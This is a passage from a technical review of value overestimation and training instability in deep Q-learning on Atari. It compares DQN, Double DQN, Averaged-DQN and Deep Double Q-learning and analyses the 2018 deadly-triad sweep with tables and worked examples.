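| Atlantis | 452% | 321% | 478% | 1,884% |

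With idle starts, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18, and both scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. With human starts, Double DQN scored higher in 41 games and lower in 8. Centipede and Atlantis were two of its clearest losses with idle starts, but it scored higher than DQN in both with human starts, so the result in a single game can depend heavily on the test.

With idle starts, the median of the per-game changes from DQN to Double DQN was about 6 points. The 21-point gain in the summary is instead the difference between the two algorithms' medians, which come from different games (Fishing Derby for DQN and Tutankham for Double DQN).

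The mean depends heavily on Video Pinball, where the human tester scored only 6% more than random play. Normalisation divides by this small difference, which gives DQN a score of 2,539% and Double DQN a score of 5,165%. This game accounts for about 54 of the 89 percentage points by which the mean rose. Without it, the mean rises from about 193% to 230%. With human starts, the tester did worse than random play at Video Pinball, so the normalised score is meaningless, yet the published table gives Double DQN 2,670%.

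The scores are of limited use for measuring instability, for two reasons. The DQN scores came from earlier publications by other teams, not from the six-seed runs in the plots. For each Double DQN run, the researchers evaluated the policy every million steps and kept the best one, so a run that peaked early and then collapsed would still get a good score.

### The argument that overestimation caused the collapses

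Sudden failures in Asterix and Wizard of Wor could have come from the general instability of off-policy learning with function approximation. Van Hasselt and colleagues considered this explanation and rejected it. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. DQN's estimates end up above the returns that its best policy earns, so they are too high.
2. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the scores start to drop when the overestimation begins.
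3. Off-policy instability could produce the same pattern.
4. But Double DQN is also off-policy, uses the same network and bootstraps too. It differs only in a term meant to reduce overestimation.
5. With that term changed, the estimates are lower and training is much more stable.
6. So the cause of the instability was overestimation.

The comparison shows that combining the three members of the deadly triad is not enough to make training collapse in these games, because Double DQN also combines them and did not collapse. It also rules out explaining DQN's collapse by a divergence that doesn't involve choosing between actions, like the one in the two-state example. Each state in that example has only one action, so DQN and Double DQN are the same algorithm and diverge at the same rate.

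The step from 4 and 5 to 6 is weaker, because the changed term does more than remove maximization bias. Suppose that shared weights, not noise, have pushed the target network's value for "left" up to 10, while its value for "right" is still correct at 0. If the main network now ranks "right" slightly higher, Double DQN's target uses the 0, while DQN's uses the 10. Double DQN has stopped the error from spreading, even though maximizing over noisy values didn't cause it. We would therefore also expect Double DQN to be more stable if generalization produced the errors and DQN's target only passed them on.

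Both causes could contribute. Maximization bias could supply a small positive error that bootstrapping and generalization then enlarge, as in the earlier example with a missing action. In that case, removing the bias would prevent the collapse, and removing the feedback might too.

DQN and Double DQN both use a target network, so the target network can't explain the difference between them. Comparing only these two algorithms also can't show how much stability comes from using a target network and how much comes from selecting and evaluating actions with different networks. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this with further variants in 2018.

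Double DQN would not break every feedback loop. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* describes a loop driven by reward. The main network has just learned from the reward, so it would probably pick the same action again, and Double DQN would keep the loop going. In the idealized case where the agent replays a single transition with reward r, the value levels off at r/(1 − γ), which is 100 when r = 1 and γ = 0.99.

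### The wrong reference value, and the problem of timing

The horizontal lines show the best policy's return, whereas overestimation is relative to the current greedy policy's return. After a collapse, the current policy's return is usually lower than the best policy's, so the plots understate the overestimation. This flaw therefore doesn't undermine the finding that DQN's estimates were too high, but it does affect premise 2, because a line based on one policy can't show when the estimates first exceeded the returns of the many policies before and after it. The two averages also cover different states, because each policy visits different ones.

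*Deep Double Q-learning* later avoided this problem by comparing estimates with returns from the same episodes, and found that Double DQN still overestimates in nearly every game.

Even with perfect measurements, the timing would fit several causes. One badly generalizing update could raise the values and put them in the wrong order at once. Or the policy could get worse first and lead the agent into unfamiliar states, where the network's estimates are poor. The experiment is more informative than the timing, because changing the target prevented both the high estimates and the falling scores. But it doesn't show which came first, since Double DQN might have had lower estimates partly because its policy stayed good.

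Wizard of Wor is also weaker evidence for the argument than the training curves suggest. With human starts, DQN scored 246 points and Double DQN 155, while random play scored 804. Only the tuned version of Double DQN beat random play, with 6,201. Tuning changed the refresh interval, the exploration settings and the last layer together, and a longer refresh interval slows bootstrapping as well as separating the two networks further. The high score therefore can't be credited to the double estimator alone.

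### Other changes that also helped

Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, also improved DQN significantly with a one-line change to its learning rule. They wanted to widen the gap between the best action and the rest, so that small errors would less often change the agent's choice, rather than to reduce overestimation. Their result gives some reason to doubt that overestimation is the main problem, since if it were, one would expect remedies aimed at it to work better than others.

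When an action leaves the agent in the same state, their simplest rule calculates the target as if the agent will repeat that action, whereas the ordinary target is based on switching to the best action. This change lowers the estimated value of bad actions. For Atari, they used rules from a broader family because exact repeats of a state are of little use to a neural network.

Under the simplest rule, the value of the repeated action can't exceed the maximum action value, so the rule's target, like Double DQN's, is never higher than the ordinary one. Any improvement could therefore come from either lower values or wider gaps between action values. The same ambiguity applies to Double DQN.

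A more recent method, from *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026), reduces overestimation without changing the target rule. It adds a fixed layer at the end of the network, which adds k times the average of the network's outputs for a state to each output. With k = 2, outputs of 3 and 1 become Q-values of 7 and 5. The difference between the actions is still 2, but their average rises from 2 to 6.

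On 57 Atari games, the method improved DQN's overall performance, widened its action gaps and greatly reduced its overestimation. Its parameter k is normally set to the number of actions. In a table with 18 actions, the update rule then moves every other action's value by 20 units for each 21 units it moves the chosen one. Most of any error is therefore shared by all the actions, and shared error doesn't add to maximization bias. This may be why overestimation fell, although the method's main aim was faster learning. Whatever the reason, how much DQN overestimates depends on both the maximum in its target and how its network shares errors between actions.

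### Averaged-DQN and the variance of the targets

Anschel, Baram and Shimkin (2016), in *Averaged-DQN*, kept the maximum and tried to reduce the noise that goes into it. They split the error in a Q-value into three parts:

Q − Q* = (Q − y) + (y − ŷ) + (ŷ − Q*).

Q* is the optimal value and y is the target that DQN computed. ŷ is the target it would have computed if the previous network had matched its own targets exactly. Suppose both next actions had a target of 5, but the previous network learned values of 5.4 and 4.7. With no reward, y is 0.99 × 5.4 = 5.35 and ŷ is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. If the new network learns 5.2 and the optimal value is 4, the three parts are −0.15, 0.40 and 0.95, which add up to the error of 1.2.

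Anschel and colleagues call the first part of the error, Q − y, the target approximation error. It can come from unfinished training, a network that is too limited, or state-action pairs missing from the replay buffer. The second part, y − ŷ, is the overestimation caused by taking a maximum over estimates that contain such errors. The third part is the error that tabular Q-learning would still have.

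Their algorithm averages the Q-values of the last K target networks before taking the maximum:

target = r + γ max [Q(s', a'; θ₁) + … + Q(s', a'; θ_K)]/K.

This takes K times as many forward passes to compute the targets, but no extra training updates.

To estimate the benefit, they analysed a chain of states with no rewards and a fixed policy, so that the maximum played no part. Let σ² be the variance of the new error that each fit adds in each state. The first state inherits errors from all the later ones, and its variance is

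σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …).

On a long chain with γ = 0.99, the variance approaches 50σ², so the typical error is about seven times that of a single fit. Averaging K networks divides the variance by at least K. If maximization bias is proportional to the typical error, averaging ten networks should reduce the bias by a factor of at least √10, or about 3.2. This proportionality holds when the actions are equally good and their errors are independent, with a distribution of fixed shape.

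That calculation assumes that errors from successive fits are uncorrelated. In DQN, each fit starts from the previous network's weights, and only 1% of the replay buffer changes between refreshes, so successive networks probably make many of the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

The method still had a large effect in the three games they tested. These are the average scores after 120 million frames, with the standard deviation over seven runs in brackets:

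| Game | DQN | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 245 (125) | 382 (20) | 382 (24) | – |
| Seaquest | 3,775 (1,576) | 5,740 (665) | 9,962 (1,947) | 10,475 (2,927) |
| Asterix | 196 (80) | 6,960 (999) | 8,008 (244) | 8,365 (619) |

In all three games, value estimates fell as K rose. The Asterix runs also confirm the collapse that van Hasselt and colleagues had seen. DQN's score levelled off after about 20 million frames, then slowly fell below the 210 points of random play. The earlier table gave DQN 6,012 points in Asterix with idle starts. The two results are compatible if that score came from a policy saved before the collapse.

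Anschel and colleagues take the Asterix result as support for the hypothesis that variance in the target approximation error is the main cause of overestimation in DQN. This is compatible with the earlier explanation, because maximization bias comes from taking a maximum over estimates that contain errors. Double DQN changes the maximization step, while Averaged-DQN reduces the errors.

Noise can also damage a policy without any upward bias, by misordering two actions with similar values. Anschel and colleagues suspect this happened in Breakout, where DQN's score sometimes dropped suddenly and usually recovered by the next evaluation. An upward bias built up over many refreshes would be unlikely to disappear so quickly. The slow decline in Asterix looks more like accumulated bias. Averaging reduced the instability in both games, so its effect can't be used to distinguish the two mechanisms.

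Averaging also slows the feedback from one set of targets to the next. In the two-state example, when the learner fits only s1 between refreshes, averaging the last ten copies cuts the weight's eventual growth from 98% to about 15% per refresh. This slowdown does not involve variance or maximization bias.

But growth of 15% per refresh would still compound enormously over the roughly 3,000 refreshes in these runs. Averaging kept Asterix stable, so DQN's failure there probably wasn't simple compounding growth. A weaker feedback loop that needs continual new errors to sustain it would fit the results better, and both remedies would weaken such a loop.

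## Later Atari measurements with two trained value functions

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Double DQN's estimates with the return of a single best policy, so they could not establish how much it still overestimated during training. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) measured this directly. Later versions of the paper are titled *Deep Double Q-learning*, which is also the name of its method (DDQL). DDQL trains two value functions instead of using an old copy of one as the second. Its variants separate the two functions to different degrees, so we can check whether scores keep rising as overestimation falls.

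### Why an older copy makes the same mistakes

Double DQN removes bias only to the extent that its main and target networks make different errors. Like the successive networks in Averaged-DQN, the two probably share many errors, because even with this study's refresh interval of 30,000 steps, at most 3% of the replay buffer is new since the main network was last copied to the target.

A simple model shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that all actions in the next state are equally good and that their errors are independent of one another. For each action, let A be the main network's error and B the target network's, both normally distributed with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. Then B equals ρA plus a part that is independent of A and averages zero. Choosing the action with the highest A doesn't change that average, so the expected bias is ρ times the bias of the ordinary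 maximum.

With ten actions, the ordinary maximum is about 1.55σ too high. A second network reduces the bias to about 0.8σ if ρ is 0.5, but only to 1.4σ if ρ is 0.9. Immediately after a refresh, ρ is 1, so the full bias returns.

### Two functions that supply each other's targets

DDQL trains two value functions, Q₁ and Q₂, and each has its own target network. The target for Q₁ is

r + γ Q₂(s', argmax Q₁(s', a; θ₁⁻); θ₂⁻),

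and the target for Q₂ swaps the two roles. Suppose the target network for Q₁ gives "left" 10 and "right" 8, while the one for Q₂ gives them 7 and 9. With no reward, the target for Q₁ is 0.99 × 7 = 6.93 and the target for Q₂ is 0.99 × 8 = 7.92. An ordinary DQN with the first set of values would use 9.9.

Each target network copies its own main network at a refresh, so action selection and evaluation still use separate functions. Both functions start from the same random weights and become different because each update draws a separate minibatch of 32 transitions for each one. Updates occur every eight steps instead of Double DQN's four, so each function gets half as many. When the agent plays, it averages the two functions and takes the action with the highest average value.

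Nagarajan and colleagues built three versions. In the standard version, the two value functions share every hidden layer and have separate output layers. Each output layer has 9,216 weights (512 for each of 18 actions) in a network of over 1.5 million, so the functions share more than 99% of their weights. An intermediate version, DM-DDQL, shares less of the network. The third, DN-DDQL, uses a separate network for each function and is the closest to the original tabular Double Q-learning.

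### Comparing estimates with returns from the same episodes

The researchers trained each algorithm for 50 million steps on 57 games, with five random seeds per game. After every 250,000 training steps, they ran the current policy for 125,000 steps. For each state the agent visited, they recorded the predicted value of the action it took and the return, which is the discounted sum of the clipped rewards that followed. They measured overestimation as the average prediction minus the average return.

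| | 2015 protocol | DDQL protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Highest Q-value in each visited state | Q-value of each action taken |
| Return | Best policy of the run, played after training | Current policy, in the same episodes |
| Game | Deterministic | Sticky actions |
| Double DQN's score | Best saved policy | Average of the last three evaluations |

With "sticky actions", the simulator has a 25% chance on each frame of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating the previous action. This prevents the agent from succeeding with a memorized sequence of moves. Reporting the last evaluations instead of the best policy helps measure instability, because a late collapse lowers the score.

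The Double DQN in this comparison has the same refresh interval, exploration rate and shared bias term as the tuned version from 2015, but uses a newer optimizer, Adam.

During evaluation the agent still takes a random action once in a thousand steps, so the measured return differs very slightly from the greedy policy's. The random actions keep the agent from getting stuck. In Breakout, for example, it has to press "fire" to launch a new ball, and a fully greedy agent that assigned a higher value to another action would never launch it.

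Evaluation episodes end after 30 minutes of game time, or 27,000 steps, even if the game isn't over. In that case, the researchers add the network's own estimate for the final state to the return, which could hide some overestimation. Discounting keeps this effect small. The estimate has a weight below 0.005 in the return from all but the last 527 or so steps, and its average weight over the whole episode is about 0.4%. If the final estimate were 10 too high, it would raise the episode's average return by only about 0.04. In 37 of the 57 games, no evaluation episode reached the time limit, and in another four, only one or two did.

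The researchers discarded episodes still in progress at the end of an evaluation phase. This could under-represent long episodes, since at most four full-length ones fit into a phase.

Errors of +10 and −10 in different states cancel out, so a result near zero does not prove that the estimates are accurate. The measure also omits the actions the agent rejected. If the network wrongly gives a good action a low value, the agent never takes it and the error doesn't count.

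### Double DQN still overestimates

Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero. DDQL also generally overestimated, but by less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games. Its score, averaged over all of training, was higher than Double DQN's in 47 games.

Nagarajan and colleagues summarized the scores with the interquartile mean. They pooled the 285 human-normalized scores (57 games with five runs each), dropped the lowest and highest quarters, and averaged the rest. A single game such as Video Pinball can't dominate this average, as it can the ordinary mean used in 2015. DDQL's interquartile mean was 1.31 times Double DQN's.

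DDQL failed to reduce overestimation in 15 games but failed to improve the score in only 10, so in at least five games the score rose without any fall in overestimation.

### From shared layers to separate networks

The less the two functions shared, the lower the estimates were relative to the returns. The intermediate version and the separate networks both often underestimated. The scores did not follow the same order. The last column counts games from the published final scores:

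| Version | Shared hidden layers | Interquartile mean compared with Double DQN | Games with a higher final score than Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQL | All | +31% | 48 |
| DM-DDQL | Some | +32% | 44 |
| DN-DDQL | None | +23% | 35 |

Separate networks removed the most overestimation but improved the score in the fewest games. In 21 games they finished behind Double DQN. The averages also hide opposite trends:

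| Game | Double DQN | DDQL | DM-DDQL | DN-DDQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 9,060 | 10,496 | 91,867 | 99,211 |
| Space Invaders | 3,544 | 5,609 | 9,559 | 7,593 |
| Seaquest | 6,415 | 19,617 | 30,658 | 9,693 |
| Phoenix | 6,246 | 14,372 | 5,121 | 5,085 |
| H.E.R.O. | 27,156 | 18,281 | 13,710 | 13,596 |
| Venture | 629 | 1,160 | 6 | 0 |

In Space Invaders, overestimation fell at every step from Double DQN to separate networks, but the score was highest for the intermediate version.

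A double estimator is expected to underestimate somewhat when the actions differ in value. The way the agent plays may add to this, because the policy based on the average of the two functions may be better than the greedy policy of either one, and the returns would then exceed what both functions predict. Underestimation can also be harmful. In the left-or-right task from *ADDQ*, it can make Double Q-learning fail with the same settings that make Q-learning fail.

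Separate networks removed so much of Double DQN's remaining overestimation on Atari that most of it probably depended on the choice between actions. Separating the two value functions should reduce maximization bias, because it makes their errors less alike. It would not stop the kind of divergence in the two-state example, which involves no choice of action. If that example had two separate weights that started from the same value and supplied each other's targets, and the learner fit only s1 between refreshes, both weights would still grow by a factor of 1.98 at each refresh.

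As in the 2015 comparison, though, generalization may still have produced many of the errors from which the maximum selects.

### Separate replay buffers

In the original Double Q-learning algorithm, each transition trains only one of the two functions. DDQL draws a separate minibatch for each function but from the same buffer, so over time both functions train on many of the same transitions. To prevent this, Nagarajan and colleagues gave each function its own buffer of 500,000 transitions and sent each new transition to one of the two buffers at random. They tested this on 11 games, including Asterix, Wizard of Wor and four others from earlier studies of overestimation.

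Overestimation again fell substantially. It moved closer to zero with shared layers, and the score dropped slightly. With separate networks, the estimates fell further and the score dropped sharply.

The lower score may not result from the lower estimates, because separate buffers also give each function less varied data. With a common buffer, a function trains on each transition about four times on average (32 draws for every eight new transitions). With its own buffer, it trains on only half of the transitions, but about eight times each. In the small simulated problems, fewer samples and more updates per sample could each hurt learning.

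This would also explain why the separate networks suffered more. Hidden layers shared by the two functions still learn from both buffers, whereas separate networks each learn from only half the data. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly suggest that separate buffers require better generalization, and that shared layers reduce this need.

### Twice as many updates

The researchers tested whether DDQL overestimates less only because each of its functions gets half as many updates, which would give errors less time to build up. They doubled the update rate on the same 11 games, so that each function got as many updates as Double DQN's network. Overestimation stayed below Double DQN's, so the lower update rate can't be the only explanation. But scores fell, both with shared layers and with separate networks.

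They suggest that slower updating helps because the agent collects more data between policy changes and reuses each transition less often. But the slower rate alone did not produce DDQL's advantage, because Double DQN's performance hardly changed when they halved its update rate on all 57 games, with three seeds each.

With the doubled update rate, the value estimates in Battle Zone diverged in the negative direction, and the researchers had to cut off their plots of overestimation at −8. Maximization bias pushes estimates up, so this divergence must also have another source, such as feedback through bootstrapping and shared weights.

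Other changes that were not aimed at overestimation also affected stability. With separate networks and a shorter refresh interval, starting the two functions from different random weights worsened performance in some games. The separate networks apparently could not learn Battle Zone when the main networks chose the actions in the targets, as in Double DQN. They did learn it when the target networks both chose and valued the actions, which keeps the targets fixed between refreshes.

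### Plain DQN under the same measurement

In their 2026 paper on sharing values across actions, Nagarajan and colleagues applied the same measurement to DQN itself. DQN overestimated in all 57 games. Adding their fixed output layer reduced overestimation in every game, in some cases far enough to cause underestimation. The published final scores rose in 43 games, tied in Montezuma's Revenge, and fell in the other 13 despite the reduced overestimation. In Venture, the score fell from 1,209 to 239.

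The DQN scores are even more informative about instability. In Asterix, the newer DQN averaged 11,726 points at the end of training, whereas the runs of Anschel and colleagues ended at 196, below random play. It finished with 4,032 in Wizard of Wor, the other game in which DQN's score had previously fallen as its estimates rose. The newer DQN still takes a maximum over its target network's values and still overestimates, but its scores didn't collapse that far. It differs from the older one in its optimizer, loss function and exploration rate, and its games have sticky actions, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

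Double DQN's advantage also largely disappears when we compare the final scores in the two papers. DQN scored higher in 29 games and Double DQN in 27, with one tie. The comparison is loose because the runs come from separate studies and Double DQN's refresh interval was three times as long. But both studies used 57 games, five seeds, the same optimizer and nearly the same evaluation. In 2015, by contrast, Double DQN scored higher in 41 of 49 games with human starts. The benefit of its target therefore seems to depend heavily on the rest of the training setup.

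Overestimation has also been measured recently outside Atari. *QSIM* (2026) studied teams of agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of combat simulations, and compared the estimated value of the team's joint action with the discounted return that followed. The baseline method, QMIX, developed a large positive error during training. Replacing the maximum in the target with an average weighted by action similarity reduced this error. An average can't exceed the maximum of the same values, so this change would lower the targets regardless of what had inflated them.

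### How closely scores follow overestimation

If overestimation were the main limit on performance, reducing it should raise scores, at least until the estimates become too low. This happened from Double DQN to DDQL, but not in the later steps. The intermediate version often underestimated and still matched DDQL's average score. Separate buffers brought the shared-layer version's estimates closer to the true returns, but its score fell slightly.

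DDQL's 31% improvement also doesn't isolate how much overestimation had lowered Double DQN's performance. The agent acts on an average of two value functions, which may cancel some of the errors that make it rank actions wrongly. Training two outputs may also improve the hidden layers they share, as Nagarajan and colleagues point out. Either effect could raise the score even if the average overestimation stayed the same. Fixed targets probably contributed less, because the shared-layer version performed similarly when its main network chose the actions.

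Nagarajan and colleagues consider it outside the scope of their study to settle how overestimation affects performance, but they describe their results as consistent with earlier findings that it can help or harm depending on the situation. They also caution that every method of separating the two functions has other effects on training, which can outweigh the benefit of lower bias.

Overestimation may help in H.E.R.O. and Gravitar. All three versions of DDQL scored well below Double DQN in both games, and the fixed output layer also lowered DQN's score in both. Inflated values may have led the agent to explore more usefully in these games. But the experiments didn't measure exploration, and these methods also changed how quickly the networks learned and which data they learned from.

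## The 2018 Atari sweep of the deadly triad

DQN can play well even though it bootstraps, learns off-policy and uses a neural network, so the deadly triad does not always ruin training. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues tried to find out when it does. They varied the strength of each ingredient and how the target estimates the next state's value, and trained every combination on 57 Atari games. Their study still appears to be the largest direct test of the triad on Atari, although its runs were a tenth as long as those in the 2015 comparison of DQN and Double DQN.

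### Turning each ingredient up or down

| What they varied | Member of the triad | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Real rewards added up before an estimate | Bootstrapping | 1, 3 or 10 |
| Network size | Function approximation | Small, medium, large, extra-large |
| Prioritized replay | Off-policy learning | 7 settings |
| Type of target | – | 4 types |

The sweep covers 3 × 4 × 7 × 4 = 336 settings. Running each setting on 57 games with three random seeds gives 57,456 training runs, each of about 20 million frames, or five million agent steps.

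To weaken bootstrapping, the target adds up n real rewards before it uses an estimate:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv,

where v is the estimated value of the state n steps later. With γ = 0.99, v has a weight of 0.99 when n is 1 and about 0.90 when n is 10. The longer target also passes information through fewer estimates. A reward 30 steps away takes 30 successive bootstraps to affect a state's value when n is 1, but only three when n is 10.

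The n rewards come from the older policy the agent was following when it stored them. Hessel (2021), a co-author of the study, describes the resulting target in the lecture slides *Deep Reinforcement Learning* as "On-policy for n steps, and then act greedy". So a larger n also changes which value the network learns. If the older policy played badly, the correct ten-step value is lower than the correct one-step value.

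All the networks had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The small network had 4 and 8 filters in its convolutional layers and 64 units in its fully connected layer. Each size up doubled these numbers, so the extra-large network had 32 and 64 filters, 512 units, and roughly 60 times as many weights as the small one. Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to diverge less, because a network that can store values more independently should behave more like a table.

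Prioritized replay (*Prioritized Experience Replay*, 2015) makes the training data more off-policy. It samples each transition with a probability proportional to |error|^α, where the error is the gap between target and estimate when the agent last used or stored that transition. With α = 0, sampling is uniform, as in DQN. If one transition has ten times the error of another, it comes up about 3 times as often with α = 1/2, 10 times with α = 1 and 100 times with α = 2.

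A correction can offset this by shrinking the updates for frequently sampled transitions. It multiplies each update by 1/(Np)^β, where N is the number of transitions in the buffer and p is the transition's probability. With β = 1, the average update is the same as under uniform sampling. *Prioritized Experience Replay* raises β gradually, reaching 1 only at the end of learning, but the sweep used either 0.4 or 0. With β = 0.4, a transition sampled 100 times as often as another still has about 16 times as much influence. The correction makes no difference when α = 0, so there are seven replay settings instead of eight.

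All 336 settings combine the three components of the triad. Even ten-step targets include a value estimate, and even uniform replay uses data from older policies. The sweep can therefore show whether strengthening a component makes instability more common, but not what happens when that component is removed.

### Four ways to value the next state

DQN and Double DQN both take the next state's value from the target network. To find out how much that matters, van Hasselt and colleagues added two targets that take it from the main network. The last column uses the earlier example, in which the target network gives "left" 10 and "right" 8, while the main network gives them 8.5 and 9:

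| Target | Formula for v | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q(s', argmax Q(s', a; θ); θ) | 9 |
| Target Q-learning (used in DQN) | Q(s', argmax Q(s', a; θ⁻); θ⁻) | 10 |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Q(s', argmax Q(s', a; θ⁻); θ) | 8.5 |
| Double Q-learning (used in Double DQN) | Q(s', argmax Q(s', a; θ); θ⁻) | 8 |

Double DQN differs from plain Q-learning in two ways. It uses different networks to choose and to value the action, and it takes the value from an older copy of the main network. Inverse double Q-learning makes only the first change. The older copy chooses the action and the main network values it, so an update that raises the main network's values can immediately raise the next target.

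Van Hasselt and colleagues could then predict the effect of each change separately. If taking values from an older copy helps, target Q-learning should diverge less often than Q-learning, and double Q-learning less often than inverse double Q-learning. (The paper prints the comparison between the two double methods backwards.) If correcting overestimation helps, inverse double Q-learning should diverge less often than Q-learning, and double Q-learning less often than target Q-learning.

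### One maximum per interval

The researchers recorded the largest absolute Q-value over each interval of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 frames and counted a value above 100 as soft divergence.

This measure can exaggerate the problem because each interval of 50,000 frames contains 12,500 agent steps, and a single extreme estimate for an action the agent never takes could be enough to pass the limit. It also misses every overestimate below 100 and includes estimates below −100, which upward bias can't explain. The rates therefore measure how often estimates became impossible, not how often or by how much DQN overestimates.

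The paper also leaves unclear whether a "run" in its percentages is one game or one setting's combined result over all 57 games. A plot in Hessel's slides suggests that the games were combined. It shows how many experiments passed 100 at each value of α, on an axis from 25 to 50. For one value of α and one of β, there are 48 settings, which makes 144 experiments with three seeds. Counting each game separately would make 8,208. About 30% of experiments soft-diverged on average across the four targets, and 30% of 144 is 43, which is within the axis range.

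If the researchers combined games by taking the median, as they did when they compared values with scores, an experiment counted as soft divergence only if its value estimates passed 100 in most games. An experiment with impossible values in 28 of the 57 games would not count. A rate of 14% would then be the share of experiments that met this threshold, not the share of games in which the method failed.

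### Estimates in the millions, but no overflow

No run overflowed, so the researchers concluded that unbounded divergence is uncommon when Q-learning uses ordinary deep networks. This fits the 0.9% divergence rate that Fu and colleagues found on small tasks, although they used a very different threshold for divergence.

However, an estimate can be absurdly large and still growing without causing overflow, because standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The optimizer, Adam, also made overflow less likely. It adjusts for the size of recent gradients, which limits how far a weight moves in one update to roughly the step size, here 0.0001, however large the error is. Over the roughly 1.2 million updates in each run, a weight could move by a few hundred at most. In the two-state example, such a limit would make growth linear instead of exponential. A network's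 outputs can grow much faster than linearly because it multiplies the weights of several layers together, but they can't keep growing exponentially. The absence of overflow is therefore weak evidence about whether the same targets would diverge under plain gradient descent.

Van Hasselt and colleagues report that the value estimates frequently rose above a million and then typically fell back below 100. Hessel's plots show this pattern in the first 3.5 million frames. The plots cover about 170,000 updates, because training began only after about 800,000 frames, when the replay buffer was 20% full.

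An estimate just above 100 could come from either fault, but an estimate of a million is hard to explain by maximization bias with errors of a fixed size. At γ = 0.99, this bias levels off at 99 times the bias of a single maximum. To reach a million, each maximum would have to be about 10,000 too high, in games where no reward exceeds 1. The errors must have grown along with the values, as they do when updates for one state also raise the value that supplies its target. Maximization bias may have started or added to this growth.

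The researchers compare the recoveries to their variant of the two-state example, in which a second learnable parameter makes the values rise and then return to zero. The similar curves do not show that the cause was the same. The replay buffer was also still filling then, and new transitions could have corrected values that the earlier data had not.

Temporary explosions can still matter. Hessel notes that they leave the value estimates poor for extended periods, during which the agent uses those estimates to choose the actions that generate its new training data.

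### How much correcting overestimation contributed

All four comparisons came out as predicted. The paper's text gives the soft-divergence rates for two of the targets, and Hessel's slides give all four:

| | Main network supplies the value | Target network supplies the value |
|---|---|---|
| Same network chooses the action | 61% (Q-learning) | 14% (target Q-learning) |
| Other network chooses the action | 33% (inverse double Q-learning) | 10% (double Q-learning) |

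Using a different network to choose the action cut the rate by 28 percentage points, or nearly half, when the target network did not supply the value, but by only 4 points, or a little over a quarter, when it did. Taking the value from the target network made a larger difference. It cut the rate by 47 points when the same network chose and valued the action, and by 23 points when different networks did.

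Together the two changes lowered the rate from 61% to 10%, a fall of 51 points. Correcting overestimation accounts for 28 of those points if the correction is added first and 4 if the target network is added first. The average is 16 points, or just under a third of the total, which leaves about two-thirds for the target network.

The separate effects of 28 and 47 points add up to 75, which is 24 more than the combined effect. Many experiments that soft-diverged under plain Q-learning would therefore probably have stayed below 100 with either change alone. One would expect this if value growth often required both an upward push from the maximum and immediate feedback through shared weights. Van Hasselt and colleagues likewise report as a key result that the triad's instabilities interact with the target's estimation errors.

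These figures are only rough estimates of what each fault contributes, because neither change affects just one fault.

Choosing the action with a different network from the one that evaluates it removes only part of the maximization bias, because a network and its older copy share many errors. The two probably shared more errors in the sweep, which refreshed the target network every 2,500 agent steps, compared with 10,000 in the 2015 comparison. The 28 and 4 points could therefore understate the effect of removing the bias completely.

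They could also overstate it, because choosing the action with a different network lowers inflated targets regardless of what inflated them. The 2015 comparison has the same problem, and inverse double Q-learning does not solve it.

The target network also has two effects. Its older values delay the feedback that drives divergence, and they slow maximization bias, which can build up by only one round per refresh. Some of the 47 points may come from the slower buildup of bias, especially in short runs.

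Finally, double Q-learning's targets can jump between refreshes. *Deep Double Q-learning* describes this as the tradeoff for Double DQN's reduced overestimation. These jumps could partly explain why the correction removed only 4 points when a target network was already supplying the value.

Preliminary tests in *Deep Double Q-learning* also bear on whether a better correction for overestimation can replace a target network. The method trains two value functions, whose errors differ more than those of a network and its older copy. But a version in which the two functions supplied each other's targets, without target networks, performed poorly. The paper attributes this to targets that shift as both functions learn. The result concerns performance rather than soft divergence, but it also suggests that delayed targets are still needed when bias is removed.

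### Longer targets

Of the three ingredients, the number of real rewards in the target, n, had the clearest effect. With plain Q-learning, 94% of runs soft-diverged when n was 1 and 21% when n was 10. The overall rate for Q-learning was 61% and each value of n had the same number of runs, so the rate when n was 3 must have been about 68%. Runs with the other three targets also soft-diverged less often when n was larger.

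Van Hasselt and colleagues take this as strong support for the idea that less bootstrapping means less divergence. But longer targets also reduce maximization bias. If each maximum is too high by c on average, every round of n-step updates changes the existing bias B to γⁿ(B + c), and it settles at

B = γⁿc/(1 − γⁿ).

At γ = 0.99, this is 99c for one step, 33c for three and 9.5c for ten:

| Steps before bootstrapping | Accumulated bias | Single-maximum bias needed to reach 100 |
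|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99c | 1.0 |
| 3 | 33c | 3.1 |
| 10 | 9.5c | 10.6 |

(The last column assumes that the true values are zero.) If c stayed the same, going from one step to ten would cut the accumulated bias by about 90%. In practice c could change, since a sum of ten rewards varies more than a single reward. Still, we would expect a sharp fall in soft divergence from either fault, so this result doesn't show which one had pushed the estimates above 100.

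Stopping the growth in the two-state example takes 19 steps even if the learner updates both states equally, so ten would not have been enough. If feedback caused the growth in the Atari runs, it must usually have been weaker than in that example.

### Larger networks

With plain Q-learning, larger networks soft-diverged more often than small ones (67% of runs versus 53%), the opposite of what the researchers expected. With double Q-learning, the rate stayed at about 10% for all sizes.

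In the small tasks of Fu and colleagues, bootstrapping did less harm to large networks, but the learner in those tests trained on every state-action pair. In Atari, a network has to generalize to screens missing from the replay buffer, and adding weights doesn't ensure that it does so well.

The step size may also have contributed. All four networks used the same one, and Adam moves each weight by a similar amount whatever the network's size. The final layer adds up the outputs of 64 units in the small network and 512 in the extra-large one, so the same change in each weight can move a Q-value about eight times as far in the larger network. Achiam and colleagues list overshooting the target as a separate way for estimates to go wrong. Testing capacity alone would have required a step size suited to each network.

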